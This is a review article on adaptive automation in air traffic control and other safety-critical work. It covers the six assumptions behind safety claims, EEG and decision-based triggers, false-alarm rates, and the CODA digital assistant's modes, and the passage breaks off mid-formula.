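# Adaptive automation and operator monitoring in safety-critical control

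## What adaptive automation is and what a safety claim about it assumes

Adaptive automation is automation that changes its own share of the work during operation. The idea comes from human factors engineering, the study of how people and machines work together, and engineers have proposed or built versions for air traffic control, aircraft cockpits and cars. An ordinary autopilot normally flies until the pilot switches it off. An adaptive one would take on part of the flying, and later hand it back, in response to heavier traffic or signs of overload or drowsiness from sensors on the pilot. Advocates hope to keep the operator busy enough to stay alert but not too busy to cope, and so keep the whole system safe.

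Suppose an air traffic controller is responsible for one sector, a block of airspace that airliners cross at cruising height. Early in the morning she has six aircraft. Her most urgent task is keeping them apart, but each aircraft also requires small tasks, such as a first radio contact, a new transponder code and a handover to the neighbouring sector. An hour later she has sixteen aircraft, and the small tasks begin to reduce the time she has for looking ahead.

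Adaptive software at an air traffic controller's desk runs in a loop that begins with sensing. The software counts aircraft and unfinished tasks, logs what she clicks, and in some designs also records signals from her heart, eyes or brain. Engineers call this operator monitoring, which means measuring a person's workload, attention, fatigue or responsiveness while they work. The software then uses these data to estimate her state. *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) describes the usual method for physiological signals. A classifier, which is a program trained on recordings from the same operator or similar ones, combines several measures into one judgement, such as high or low workload.

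The system then compares the load with a threshold. If there were only one threshold, a load hovering around it would make the automation switch on and off every few seconds. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, therefore use two. The load must stay above the upper threshold for a minimum time before their assistant takes more initiative, and below the lower one for at least as long before it takes less.

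Once the load has stayed high for long enough, the software takes over tasks from the controller, and the screen has to show her that it has. Without that signal, she may repeat a handover the software has already made, or skip one she wrongly believes it has made. When the traffic thins, the software returns the tasks to her, again with a signal. The measured condition that makes the automation take on or give back work is called the trigger.

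Automation is adaptable when the controller decides when to pass tasks to the machine, for instance by pressing a button. Veyrié and colleagues call a system hybrid when either the controller or the machine can start the change, but Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues count such systems as adaptive too in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*.

Some terms describe the operator. Workload is the effort a person needs to meet the demands of a task. Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for rare events. Situation awareness means perceiving the current situation, understanding it, and projecting how it will develop in the near future. For example, an air traffic controller sees two aircraft, understands that both are climbing towards the same level, and expects them to meet in four minutes. An operator is out of the loop when, after passive supervision, they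 no longer know the situation well enough to take over. Low workload does not prevent this and may contribute to it.

An unsafe state is a condition the system must never enter. For the controller it is loss of separation, which in much en-route airspace means two aircraft are less than five nautical miles apart horizontally while also less than 1,000 feet apart vertically. A safety claim is a statement that the system stays out of unsafe states under specified conditions. "This assistant keeps aircraft apart" becomes a safety claim only once it includes such conditions, for instance that there are at most twenty aircraft and that the workload estimate is never more than thirty seconds old.

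### Why anyone wanted automation that varies

The case for varying automation grew out of criticism of fixed automation. In *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating the easy parts of a job can make the remaining parts harder. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary set of remaining tasks, which includes handling abnormal situations. By then the operator's skills have faded, because manual control loses its timing without practice and rarely used knowledge of the plant is slow to recall. Yet when an operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so they need more skill than on an ordinary shift.

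Watching the machine does not make up for this. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies by Mackworth showing that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for only about half an hour. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until recovery is no longer possible. Operators also need time to understand the current state of the process. In manually run plants, they might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, whereas an operator who has to act seconds after an alarm works from minimal information. This is the out-of-the-loop problem, and Bainbridge concluded from it that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

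*The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies the argument to the discipline itself. Human factors engineers tend to treat variation in how people perform as a liability and try to remove it through training, procedures or automation, but few of their remedies would work without people who adapt. Any safety claim that ends with "and otherwise the operator takes over" relies on this adaptability.

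If too much automation dulls the operator and too little overloads her, the natural remedy is to vary the amount. Bainbridge reports that Ephrath and Young found manual control better when people had a single control loop to manage, and an autopilot better in the complex environment of a cockpit simulator, which suggests that automation helps most when the load is high. But she also quotes an observation by Sinaiko that should worry designers of adaptable systems. People let the computer do most of the task assignment when loads were light, but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy.

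Hancock and colleagues trace the idea of adaptive automation back to the computer scientist Licklider in 1960. Rouse, an engineer, developed it for aircraft in the 1970s. He recalled that pilots who heard about it in 1974 and 1975 responded with anything from "thoughtful cautions to outright ridicule". In 1985 Hancock, Chignell and Loewenthal proposed shifting tasks according to physiological signals, and the US Navy later funded a research programme on intelligent cockpits. The Navy's interest also led to a 1992 report, *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, in which Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues acknowledged that design guidance still rested mostly on "armchair" analysis and experience with older systems. Two decades later Hancock and colleagues cited experiments in which adaptive automation at least partly reduced unbalanced workload, loss of situation awareness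 and complacency, which is over-reliance on automation that usually works.

### What the automation takes over, and when

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the functions a machine can take over into four stages in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues (2002) applied these stages to air traffic control in *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages*. A radar that follows an aircraft, instead of sweeping past it as a conventional one does, automates the gathering. Software that projects flight paths and flags possible conflicts automates the analysis. A clearance is the controller's permission to fly a certain route or level, or to land. An aid that recommends which clearance to give next automates part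 of the decision, and a system that issues the clearance by itself automates the action.

Within a stage, the machine can do more or less of the work. MITRE, an American research organisation, summarises a five-step scale by Endsley and Kiris. At the first step, the person does everything. At the second, the system suggests and the person decides. At the third, the system decides but needs the person's consent to act. At the fourth, the system acts unless the person vetoes it, and at the fifth, the person has no part. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) presents the middle steps as a way to keep the operator involved. Adaptive automation moves along this scale, or from stage to stage, while the work goes on.

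In their Navy report, Parasuraman and colleagues discuss four classes of trigger for a change in automation. The simplest is critical events, where the software responds to something in the outside world, whatever the state of the operator. On warships with the Aegis defence system, for example, an enemy aircraft at a specified range could make the computer prepare a missile, while the operator would still press the fire button. People can understand such rules in advance, and nobody has to wear a sensor. But the rule also applies when the operator is coping well, and it doesn't help an operator who is struggling with a situation that no rule describes.

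Measured performance reflects the individual operator's load more closely. But a skilled operator can hold the main task steady while running out of capacity, so researchers often add a secondary task, such as watching a gauge, and treat a decline in it as a sign of overload. Parasuraman and colleagues require such a measure to be sensitive, meaning that it changes when the load changes, and diagnostic, meaning that it shows which part of the person's capacity is under strain. When they wrote, researchers had made much more progress on sensitivity than on diagnosis. People also manage their own load by planning ahead or postponing what can wait, so the same traffic does not load two controllers equally.

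Physiological triggers use heart rate, pupils, eye movements or, in one well-developed line of research, brain signals. They suit work in which the operator mostly watches and rarely acts, because the body keeps producing signals when there is little behaviour to measure. These signals can be hard to interpret. Unlike a reaction time of 200 milliseconds, the size of a brain response in microvolts means little without knowing how it was recorded.

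Instead of measuring the operator, software can use a model to calculate the load a set of tasks should produce or what the person is probably trying to do. Some of these models treat the operator as a server with a queue of tasks. In a 1979 experiment by Chu and Rouse, which Bainbridge describes, the computer took over decisions based on the length of the queue. It did so when one other task was waiting and the operator was controlling by hand, or when three were waiting and the autopilot was flying. A model needs no electrodes, but it is only as accurate as the theory behind it, and a complex job may need several models. Designers can also combine methods, for instance by changing the automation only when a critical event occurs and a workload measure confirms that the change is needed.

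### The six assumptions

For the loop at the controller's desk to keep her aircraft apart, six things have to be true.

- The *measurement assumption* is that the monitor reads the operator or the system correctly and in time. It fails when a pilot is absorbed in a crowded display but could easily handle speech, and a monitor that registers only "high load" takes the radio away from him.
- The *prediction assumption* is that the measured quantity does foretell unsafe performance. It fails when the controller's workload stays moderate all morning and she overlooks a conflict because she misread one flight level.
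- The *relief assumption* is that changing the division of work at that moment helps more than the change itself disturbs. It failed in a study by Ephrath that Bainbridge cites, where performance was worse with computer aid because the operators made the decisions anyway and then had the computer to check as well.
- The *automation assumption* is that the automation performs correctly the work it is given. It fails when the software takes over the handovers at the busiest moment and sends a flight to the wrong sector.
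- The *independence assumption* is that the automation does not distort the measurements that regulate it. It fails when a new window on the screen draws the controller's eyes and the eye tracker registers the extra glances as overload.
- The *fallback assumption* is that whoever receives control when something fails can handle it in the time left. It fails when the software crashes at the peak of traffic and returns ten routine jobs to a controller who has not followed them for twenty minutes.

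If any one of these six assumptions fails, the safety claim is no longer justified, although the failure alone does not make two aircraft collide. The controller may notice the problem, and most of the sky is empty. All six assumptions are also much harder to satisfy together than any one alone. If each held on 95 occasions out of 100, and their failures were unrelated, all six would hold on only about 74. Mathematical guarantees also depend on assumptions, since a theorem about safe control covers only systems that meet its premises.

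Two assumptions failed together in the experiment by Kaber and colleagues. Forty students worked on a much simplified air traffic task. They searched a radar screen through a small movable window and had to clear each aircraft for landing before it reached the centre or collided with another. On a second screen they watched a gauge and corrected its pointer. The air traffic task switched to its automated mode when a student's gauge score fell more than one standard deviation below that student's training average, and returned to manual control when the score rose to one standard deviation above it. Four groups each had one stage of the task automated in this way, and a fifth worked manually throughout.

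The group with automated analysis got a table listing every aircraft with its speed, distance and possible collisions. These students' gauge scores were worse with the table than without it, and significantly worse than those of the groups for whom the computer moved the search window or issued the clearances. The relief assumption failed, probably because reading the table took attention and thought. The independence assumption also failed, because the table lowered the score that was supposed to show when a student had recovered. This made a return to manual control less likely, so the automation tended to stay on, although the designers had expected the loop to correct itself.

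A different aid might have avoided this. In the same experiment, automating the action stage worked well. By their second trial, students in that group did better than students who had no automation, even during their manual periods. Kaber and colleagues conclude that people adapt more easily to changes in automation when it gathers information or carries out actions than when it analyses information or makes decisions. But this is an experimental result, and it cannot be assumed to hold in a control centre.

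Each assumption has to hold on an ordinary working night, with the people and equipment available. The students had less than an hour of training and worked in twenty-minute trials. An experimenter with an earpiece listened for a beep and then pressed the key that switched the automation on or off, so the software never had to make the change unaided. In an exchange with Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models built on stages of information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that research should move from constrained, artificial situations towards the problems of real ones. Bainbridge also noted a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. A test of the fallback assumption with experienced staff can therefore become outdated even if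 the software does not change.

### Why a better average is not enough

Most experiments in this field compare average performance, which can improve while the dangerous cases get worse. The Navy report describes a helicopter simulation by Bortolussi and Vidulich in which an automatic altitude hold improved the pilots' performance and left them with a low workload. During hover, however, they were significantly slower to respond to unexpected events. The automation would look like a success if judged only on routine flying, but a safety claim would also depend on what those events were and how many seconds the pilots had to respond.

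In a 2010 analysis, Wickens and others found that a higher degree of automation did not necessarily worsen people's response to failures. Writing in the joint article by Hancock and colleagues, Wickens doubts that more automation inevitably improves routine work but worsens performance when something fails, which he calls long-held conventional wisdom. He suggests that intuitive displays and training for the unexpected may explain the 2010 finding. How well operators handle failures still has to be measured in each system, by making the automation fail and observing what they do.

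Kaber and colleagues recorded near-collisions in their simulation, but the results they give for the air traffic task are percentages of aircraft cleared. A count of near-collisions would have been more relevant to safety, but it would still have shown little about a real sector, because all their trials together amount to less than 27 hours of control. If a sector lost separation once in 10,000 hours, a 27-hour test would have about one chance in 370 of containing a single case. The test would almost certainly record no losses of separation whether an aid doubled the danger or halved it.

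## Automation triggered by controllers' brain signals

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the small voltages that brain activity produces on the scalp. In 1995 Pope and colleagues described a system that changed the level of automation according to the ratio of fast to slow brain waves, and two later laboratory studies found that such systems lowered workload. In 1996 Byrne and Parasuraman wrote that using brain signals to control automation "may require years of effort". In *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016) tried this in a realistic air traffic simulator.

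### Simplifying the screen when the load rises

Twelve students took part, on average 23 years old and near the end of their three-year training at the École Nationale de l'Aviation Civile in Toulouse. Each sat at a large radar screen, with a second screen for entering instructions, and wore nine electrodes. The software corrected the signal for blinks, cut it into overlapping two-second pieces and discarded pieces spoiled by speech or movement. It then calculated the strength of theta and alpha waves in each remaining piece. When a task gets harder, theta waves (roughly 4 to 8 cycles per second) tend to strengthen over the front of the head, while alpha waves (roughly 8 to 13) tend to weaken further back. The researchers set the frequency bands separately for each student because the alpha peak lies at a slightly different frequency in each person.

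To calibrate the system, each student worked through three minutes of easy traffic and three minutes of hard traffic. An algorithm picked out the features that best separated the two recordings and gave each a weight. During the experiment proper the software then calculated

*y*(*t*) = *b* + Σ *wᵢ fᵢ*(*t*)

where *fᵢ*(*t*) is the strength of feature *i* at time *t* (theta waves at one frontal electrode, say), *wᵢ* is its weight and *b* is a constant. The workload index was the average of *y* over 30 seconds. Controllers and human factors experts helped to choose that length, as a compromise between following the load closely and changing the display too often.

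The researchers also set a separate threshold for each student. They trained the algorithm on nine tenths of the calibration data, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every tenth had served as the test. They then chose the threshold that came closest to catching all of the hard traffic without flagging any of the easy traffic. At that threshold, the algorithm was right 75% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points between students. Averaging over 30 seconds should have improved on this figure, but the training and test data came from the same few minutes of the same day, which made the test easier.

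When the index rose above the threshold, the radar screen changed in four ways. It showed only critical alerts, put a blue background on the label of the aircraft calling on the radio, and removed aircraft that would never enter the sector. It also showed collision warnings as a box shrinking around the label instead of the usual blinking colour. These aids helped with gathering and analysing information but did none of the controlling. Two of them worked by hiding information, so the automation assumption applies to the filter, because if it hides the wrong aircraft, it does so when the student is busiest.

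Each student worked two comparable 15-minute scenarios in random order, one with the aids available and one with them disabled, and EEG was recorded in both. The first five minutes were easy and the last five hard, and the analysis excluded the transition between them. The aids switched on more often in the hard period than in the easy one (p = 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about 4 of 100 such experiments). Without the aids, the workload index rose from the easy to the hard period (p = 0.03). With the aids, it did not rise significantly (p = 0.65), and it was lower in the hard period than without them (p = 0.04). The students also worked faster with the aids (p = 0.045), as measured by an average of seven interaction times, such as the time needed to pass an aircraft to the next sector, adjusted for the number of aircraft. Their own workload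 ratings on the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire, were also lower with the aids, but not significantly (p = 0.068).

These results are encouraging but fragile, and they come from a small experiment. Aricò and colleagues ran seven such tests, and the four significant p-values lie between 0.03 and 0.045. A strict correction for multiple testing would require a value below about 0.007. The same index both operated the switch and supplied the main evidence that the switch worked. Removing aircraft from a screen changes what the student sees, which might alter the brain signal even if the work gets no easier. That would violate the independence assumption.

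The experiment left out the most interesting comparison, a screen with the four aids permanently on. Aricò and colleagues argue that permanent aids could push workload too low, but they did not test this, so we can't tell whether the students benefited from the timing of the aids or simply from having them. The performance index also did not include separation between aircraft, so quicker clicks don't show that separation was safer.

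### Giving work back when attention fades

By 2019, several of the same researchers expected that controllers would soon spend most of their time supervising automation, and that boredom would then be a bigger danger than overload. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues, 2019) describes the system they built in response, the Vigilance and Attention Controller, which reduces the automation when the operator's attention fades.

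Fourteen professional Italian controllers, on average 45 years old, supervised simulated arrivals and departures at Munich airport in 45-minute scenarios with about 100 aircraft each. At the highest level of automation, software planned the arrivals and sent the aircraft their commands. The controllers were told to step in only when two aircraft risked losing separation, which seldom happened. At the lower level, they had to do some of the tasks by hand.

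The signal processing resembled that used in 2016, with 15 electrodes and with beta waves, a faster rhythm associated with alertness, added to theta and alpha. The calibration was different, because controllers cannot become inattentive on command. Each controller monitored automated traffic for 15 minutes and answered two questions about it, at minutes three and five. Controllers knew there would be two questions but not when, so they could relax after the second. The researchers labelled the first five minutes "high vigilance" and the last five "low vigilance", and trained the algorithm to tell them apart. Earlier studies supported this labelling, having found significant declines in vigilance after ten minutes of monotonous work. But the labels were based on elapsed time, and no test confirmed that each controller had become less attentive. An algorithm trained this way can also learn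 any other change that occurs over the 15 minutes.

In one scenario, the automation stayed at its highest level throughout. In the other, the system checked the vigilance score every five minutes and set the automation level accordingly. The order of the scenarios was random. The average vigilance score, on a scale from 0 (low) to 1 (high), was 0.51 with the adaptive system and 0.42 with fixed automation (p = 0.0023). The controllers spent 39% of the time in the "low vigilance" range with the adaptive system, compared with 60% with fixed automation (p = 0.002). The score fell by 21.4% between the first and last five minutes with the adaptive system and by 49.9% without it.

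Eye tracking gave some support besides the EEG. Controllers looked at newly arrived aircraft sooner with the adaptive system (p = 0.045). They also made slightly fewer fixations per second (4.3 versus 4.6). Di Flumeri and colleagues interpret this as more careful looking, but they acknowledge that more fixations could equally mean more monitoring. The questionnaires on workload and mind wandering showed no significant differences.

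The effects on vigilance are larger and statistically firmer than the 2016 effects on workload, and the participants were professionals. However, the experiment did not measure how well they did the job, which the researchers considered impossible because a controller who leaves everything to the automation takes no actions to measure. The prediction assumption therefore remains untested, since nobody knows whether a controller with a score of 0.51 catches more conflicts than one with 0.42. The effect on vigilance is also unsurprising, because people who have to do something are more awake than people who only watch. Di Flumeri and colleagues recognise this and propose a further comparison in which the automation changes at random times, which would test whether controllers do equally well without the brain measurements.

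This system returns work to the controller when it estimates that he is least alert. A mistake just after the switch would undermine the assumption that he can serve as a fallback, but a 45-minute average could easily hide it.

### A trigger that judges the decision

*Adaptive Automation Based on Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making* (IJtsma, Borst and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment at Delft University of Technology in which automation responded to controllers' decisions, without using sensors on the body. The work started from the observation that controllers create part of their own workload. In one study of real alert data, half of the short-term conflict alerts led to a solution that set off further alerts. The software therefore classed a decision as bad if it increased the number of conflicting pairs, meaning pairs of aircraft whose projected paths would bring them within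 five nautical miles of each other in the next five minutes.

Eighteen students and staff with some experience of air traffic control tasks used only heading changes to guide aircraft through a sector where three streams of traffic crossed at two points. After one, two or three bad decisions, depending on the run, the software began to recommend solutions for 30 seconds. Participants had 15 seconds to accept or reject each recommendation, and if they did neither, the software carried it out. A fourth run was entirely manual.

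The strictest setting, which gave help after a single bad decision, reduced the median number of conflict alerts from two to zero, significantly fewer than in each of the other three runs. Help after two or three bad decisions did not significantly reduce alerts compared with manual control. Participants also gave fewer heading commands under the strictest setting, but their total number of actions did not fall, because they also had recommendations to accept or reject.

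The design was supposed to reduce workload, but workload did not change significantly on either of two rating scales. Frustration contributed more to workload under the stricter settings. Some participants had planned two or three moves ahead, and the software, which had no access to their plans, interrupted them with a different solution. IJtsma and colleagues describe occasional "fights" between participant and automation, even when the automation's solution was better.

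For a safety claim, this trigger has an advantage over an EEG index because it measures a projected loss of separation. The prediction assumption therefore doesn't depend on interpreting brain signals, and the experiment counted something close to the unsafe state. But the trigger responds only to actions. A controller who overlooks a conflict and does nothing has not made a bad decision by this definition, and would have to rely on the ordinary conflict warnings. The Delft experiment also has the same gap as the 2016 experiment, since no participant worked with the recommendations permanently on.

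### How rare overload multiplies false alarms

A detector's usefulness depends on how often the thing it detects occurs, as well as on its accuracy. In a hypothetical example, a controller is overloaded for 24 minutes of a 480-minute shift, or 5% of the time. A detector checks for overload once a minute. It flags 90% of the overloaded minutes (its sensitivity) and correctly gives no alarm in 90% of the others (its specificity).

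The detector raises a correct alarm in 21.6 of the 24 overloaded minutes. It also raises a false one in 10% of the other 456 minutes, which adds 45.6. Of about 67 alarms, then, about 22 are correct, or roughly one in three. In general, if *p* is the share of overloaded minutes, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, the share of correct alarms is

*sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*))

The table repeats the calculation for two other hypothetical detectors. The second row uses 75% for both values, which was the average calibration accuracy in the 2016 experiment.

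| Sensitivity / specificity | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct | Overloaded minutes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 90% | 21.6 | 45.6 | 32% | 2.4 |
| 75% / 75% | 18.0 | 114.0 | 14% | 6.0 |
| 90% / 99% | 21.6 | 4.6 | 83% | 2.4 |

This problem is hard to see in experiments because they make overload common. In the Toulouse scenarios, the hard period was as long as the easy one. With overload in half of all minutes, the first detector in the table would be right nine times out of ten. Real alarms would also come in clusters. Requiring the load to stay high for a minimum time, as Veyrié and colleagues do in their assistant, would remove many brief false alarms, but it would not help with a controller whose brain signals look "overloaded" all morning for some other reason.

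The harm from a false trigger depends on what it sets off. With the Toulouse aids, a controller who is coping well loses sight of aircraft and alerts she may have wanted to see. In the vigilance experiment, an attentive controller gets five minutes of extra manual work. Under the Delft rules, an unwanted recommendation becomes an instruction to an aircraft unless the controller reads and vetoes it within 15 seconds. If two in three alarms are wrong, she will probably also begin to ignore them, including the correct ones.

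A missed trigger seems less harmful as long as nobody has come to depend on the system, since it leaves the controller where she would have been without it. But if managers assign her more traffic because the software will help when she is overloaded, then during every minute of overload it misses, she is handling more aircraft than she would otherwise have had, without the software's help.

### New people, new days and real vehicles

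The main aim of the early experiments, from 2016 to 2019, was to show that the loop could run at all. Many researchers have since studied whether the measurements remain reliable outside the conditions in which they were calibrated, and the results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed.

The measurement assumption is hardest to meet for new people. In *ProtoGIB-Workload*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the EEG of eight air traffic controllers in five simulated situations, from rest to emergency handling. Their algorithm identified the situation correctly 81.9% of the time when it had trained on earlier data from the same controller, but 29.3% of the time for a new controller. Guessing among five equally common situations would give 20%. Twelve competing methods scored between 19.9% and 25.9% on new controllers.

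Zhang and colleagues cite neuroscience that may explain the drop. The pattern of connections between brain regions often differs more between two people doing the same task than within one person across tasks, so an algorithm can learn to recognise its training subjects instead of their load. The drop also partly reflects the fine distinctions the algorithm had to make and the small number of subjects. On two public datasets with 48 and 36 subjects, where the algorithm only had to separate rest from activity, accuracy on new people fell much less, from 96.1% to 80.8% and from 87.5% to 74.9%. But distinguishing rest from mental arithmetic is very different from distinguishing a busy controller from an overloaded one.

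*DMG-GCN* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, achieved 80.3% on unseen people in a study of 21 air traffic trainees and three levels of workload. This is far better than 29.3% and shows that poor transfer is not inevitable. However, the conditions were favourable. The trainees sat in a quiet laboratory with their hands in a fixed position, and the scenarios excluded emergencies. At the lowest workload level they could read the key information on the screen, while at the middle level they had to remember it from a voice message, so the algorithm may partly have learned to distinguish reading from listening.

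Other signals are also hard to use on new people. In *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking* (2026), researchers analysed the facial movements of 72 people as they worked on several tasks at once. Accuracy on new people was 43.1% from facial movement and 51.3% from task performance. The same problem matters for cameras that monitor drivers, which have to work for anyone who drives the car.

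Even the same person's brain signals change from one day to the next. *EEG-Driven Decoding Framework for Passenger Hazard Perception in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2026) studied car passengers noticing danger rather than controllers managing traffic, but it isolates the effect of testing on a different day. Every algorithm did worse on recordings from another day. The best reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its hit rates for each category) of 0.77, and the others between 0.54 and 0.73. *Beyond Hearing* (2025), which used sensors built into earphones, found a similar order of difficulty across a range of tasks, with scores of 70.0% for familiar users in a new session and 58.6% for new users.

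In real operations, vibration and bad connections can disrupt sensors, and people may not respond as theory predicts. Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues (2026), in *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue*, tested 14 professional train drivers in a simulator and six others on a closed railway line in Saxony. Every driver drove for 15 minutes, spent an hour on a tiring memory task and then drove again. Drivers in both settings reported feeling sleepier afterwards. None of the three EEG markers changed in the direction that earlier research had predicted. Heart rate variability and breathing rate changed as predicted in both settings, but no comparison for any sensor reached statistical significance. On the trains, vibration interrupted USB connections and the sensors overloaded the Bluetooth link, leaving usable blink data for only three of the six drivers.

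The reaction times are the hardest finding to reconcile with the prediction assumption. The drivers had to sound the horn when they saw an orange object beside the track. In the simulator, they responded faster after the tiring task, in 3.7 seconds instead of 4.5, and the three drivers with usable data on the real line improved even more. Practice may well explain this. Still, a monitor that correctly detected their sleepiness and intervened would have done so when their measured responses were getting faster. The opposite mismatch also occurs. Bosch and colleagues review older studies of the dead man's handle, a device that train drivers must keep operating to prove they are awake, and report that drivers can learn to operate it automatically while their vigilance declines.

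*On Error Classification from Physiological Signals within Airborne Environment* (2025) reports that EEG identified operators' errors during actual flight with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 51.5% for heart signals. The fixed order of the tasks weakens the result, since fatigue or learning could have changed the signals along with the errors, but it is still evidence that EEG can work in a moving aircraft. Heart measurements looked most promising in the train study, but that study was about fatigue rather than errors, and a sensor that suits one may be useless for the other. According to *Workload analysis of pilot steep turn maneuvers using SR20 aircraft and EEG*, most EEG research on pilots' workload has used simulators rather than real flights.

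The closest recent test of the relief assumption comes from pilot training. *Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System* (van Weelden, Prinsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a virtual-reality simulator that used an EEG classifier to adjust the difficulty of exercises for 15 Dutch military pilots. After each two-minute exercise, the system made the next one easier if the classifier had detected high workload and harder if it had detected low workload. Workload, engagement, simulator sickness and flying performance did not differ significantly between this version and a fixed sequence from easy to hard.

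The failure probably began with the workload measurement. The classifier had been trained on six other pilots, whose extra load came from a listening task, whereas the new pilots had to cope with fog and missing instruments. For five of the 15 new pilots, it produced the same result after every exercise, regardless of difficulty. Because those five received no real adaptation, the experiment cannot show whether well-timed adaptation would help. Ten of the pilots preferred the adaptive version once they knew what it was. One of them liked its unpredictability, which a random sequence would also have provided.

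### Calibration and combined signals

Aricò and Di Flumeri calibrated their systems on each participant shortly before the test, so poor transfer from one person to another does not count directly against their results. Van Weelden and colleagues likewise recommend, based on their own experiment, a short calibration for every pilot, for instance a recording with closed eyes to find the individual alpha peak. They also advise developers to collect training data on the system's intended task.

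In the editorial *Passive brain-computer interfaces*, Ronca, Longo and colleagues (2026), including Aricò, write that heavy calibration may be acceptable in a laboratory but makes wide use difficult. They also list long-term stability among the unsolved problems, and the day-to-day losses above suggest that a controller might have to repeat calibration often, perhaps before every shift. A recording with closed eyes takes only a minute, but it shows where her alpha peak lies and not how her brain responds to too much traffic. Measuring that response requires recordings of her while she is overloaded, and no one can safely overload her while she is controlling real aircraft.

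The other proposal is to combine signals. *Spatial–Temporal EEG Imaging for Dual-Loop Neuro-Adaptive Simulation* cites studies from industrial settings and control rooms in which EEG and eye tracking together classified workload better than either alone. In the illustrative shift, suppose two detectors, each 90% sensitive and 90% specific, must agree to trigger an alarm. If their errors are unrelated, false alarms fall from 45.6 to 4.6 and about 81% of the remaining alarms are correct, but the missed minutes rise from 2.4 to 4.6.

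Assuming that the errors are unrelated is optimistic, because when a controller turns her head to talk to a colleague, the movement can disturb both the electrodes and the eye tracker. The gain from combining measures can also be small. In the study of 72 people, the best combination of facial movement and task performance reached 52.9% on new people, 1.6 points more than performance alone. Van Weelden and colleagues also suggest adding performance to the EEG. This is sensible in an exercise with known targets, but in highly automated control there may be little performance to measure, as Di Flumeri and colleagues found.

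Even with better detectors, researchers would still not know whether the timing of the help matters. Van Weelden and colleagues call for a comparison with sham adaptation, in which the difficulty appears to respond to the pilot but actually follows a fixed or random order. Di Flumeri and colleagues proposed a similar comparison in 2019.

As of mid-2025, systems that monitor air traffic controllers had not moved beyond testing, according to Grzeszczuk, Pochwatko and colleagues (2025), whose paper *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks* draws on first-hand experience in an airport control tower. They propose starting with volunteers playing simple computer games, dropping the sensors that add nothing, and moving through more realistic simulators to tests on the job. They warn that this last step may disrupt the work and require certification.

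## A digital assistant that takes more initiative as the controller's load rises

CODA, the COntroller adaptive Digital Assistant, has reached the simulator stage. A European team designed it for sectors that aircraft cross at cruising height. The project ran from September 2023 to February 2026, with nine partners and a budget of about €2.15 million, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the body behind the European Union's air traffic research programme. According to CORDIS's progress report, *COntroller adaptive Digital Assistant*, the software is meant to predict the coming traffic, estimate whether the controller can handle it, and then raise the level of automation, switch on further tools or request a split of the sector.

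The rules that Veyrié and colleagues published in 2026 are detailed enough to work through by hand.

### What the assistant may take over

CODA has three modes. In Manual mode, the assistant watches and informs the controller, who is responsible for every task. In Proactive-Light, it recommends taking over a task and waits for her approval. In Proactive-Strong, it takes the task, notifies her immediately and gives her a short time to veto. Veyrié and colleagues chose three modes because more would make it harder to remember what the assistant does in each, while two would leave nothing between full manual control and automation that starts by itself.

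In every mode, the assistant may take only supporting tasks. These tasks must not create or change a clearance that separation depends on, or immediately affect the distance between aircraft. They must be limited in duration and consequences. The controller must be able to see, interrupt and reverse them, and it must be clear from the traffic and radio situation who is doing what. The controller always detects and resolves conflicts, steers aircraft by headings, puts them into holding patterns and handles emergencies herself. She also keeps any flight involved in a known or suspected conflict.

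The same action can fall on either side of this line, as these examples from the design show.

| Task | The assistant may help when | The controller keeps it when |
|---|---|---|
| New transponder code | the change is routine | it is part of an abnormal situation |
| Standard arrival route | the route fits the normal flow | the choice affects a conflict or an unstable sequence |
| Handover to the next sector | conditions are normal | the two sectors are still negotiating |
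| Speed change | it smooths the flow | it keeps aircraft apart |
| Direct route | it shortens a conflict-free flight | it solves or avoids a conflict |

The line therefore depends partly on the controller's intentions, which the software cannot observe. Suppose she delays a routine speed change to keep a gap open for a third aircraft. The software records this only as an unfinished flow task. Veyrié and colleagues acknowledge such cases and expect her to reject the proposal or take the task back, but she then has to notice the proposal while she is busy. At Delft, a similar lack of access to people's plans led to the "fights" between participants and automation. The rule about conflicts is also incomplete, because it protects a flight only after a person or system has detected its conflict.

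### From three readings to one score

The assistant chooses its mode based on three indices. Traffic, *T*, reflects the number of aircraft, the flights entering and leaving the sector, and how their paths converge. Task load, *L*, reflects routine tasks such as code changes and handovers. Operator state, *M*, combines sensor-based estimates of workload, stress, fatigue and vigilance. A higher *M* means the controller needs more support.

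Each index has a current level and a predicted one, and each level is low (1), medium (2) or high (3). For any index *X*, the software calculates

*S*<sub>X</sub> = *w*<sub>c</sub>*X*<sub>c</sub> + *w*<sub>p</sub>*X*<sub>p</sub>

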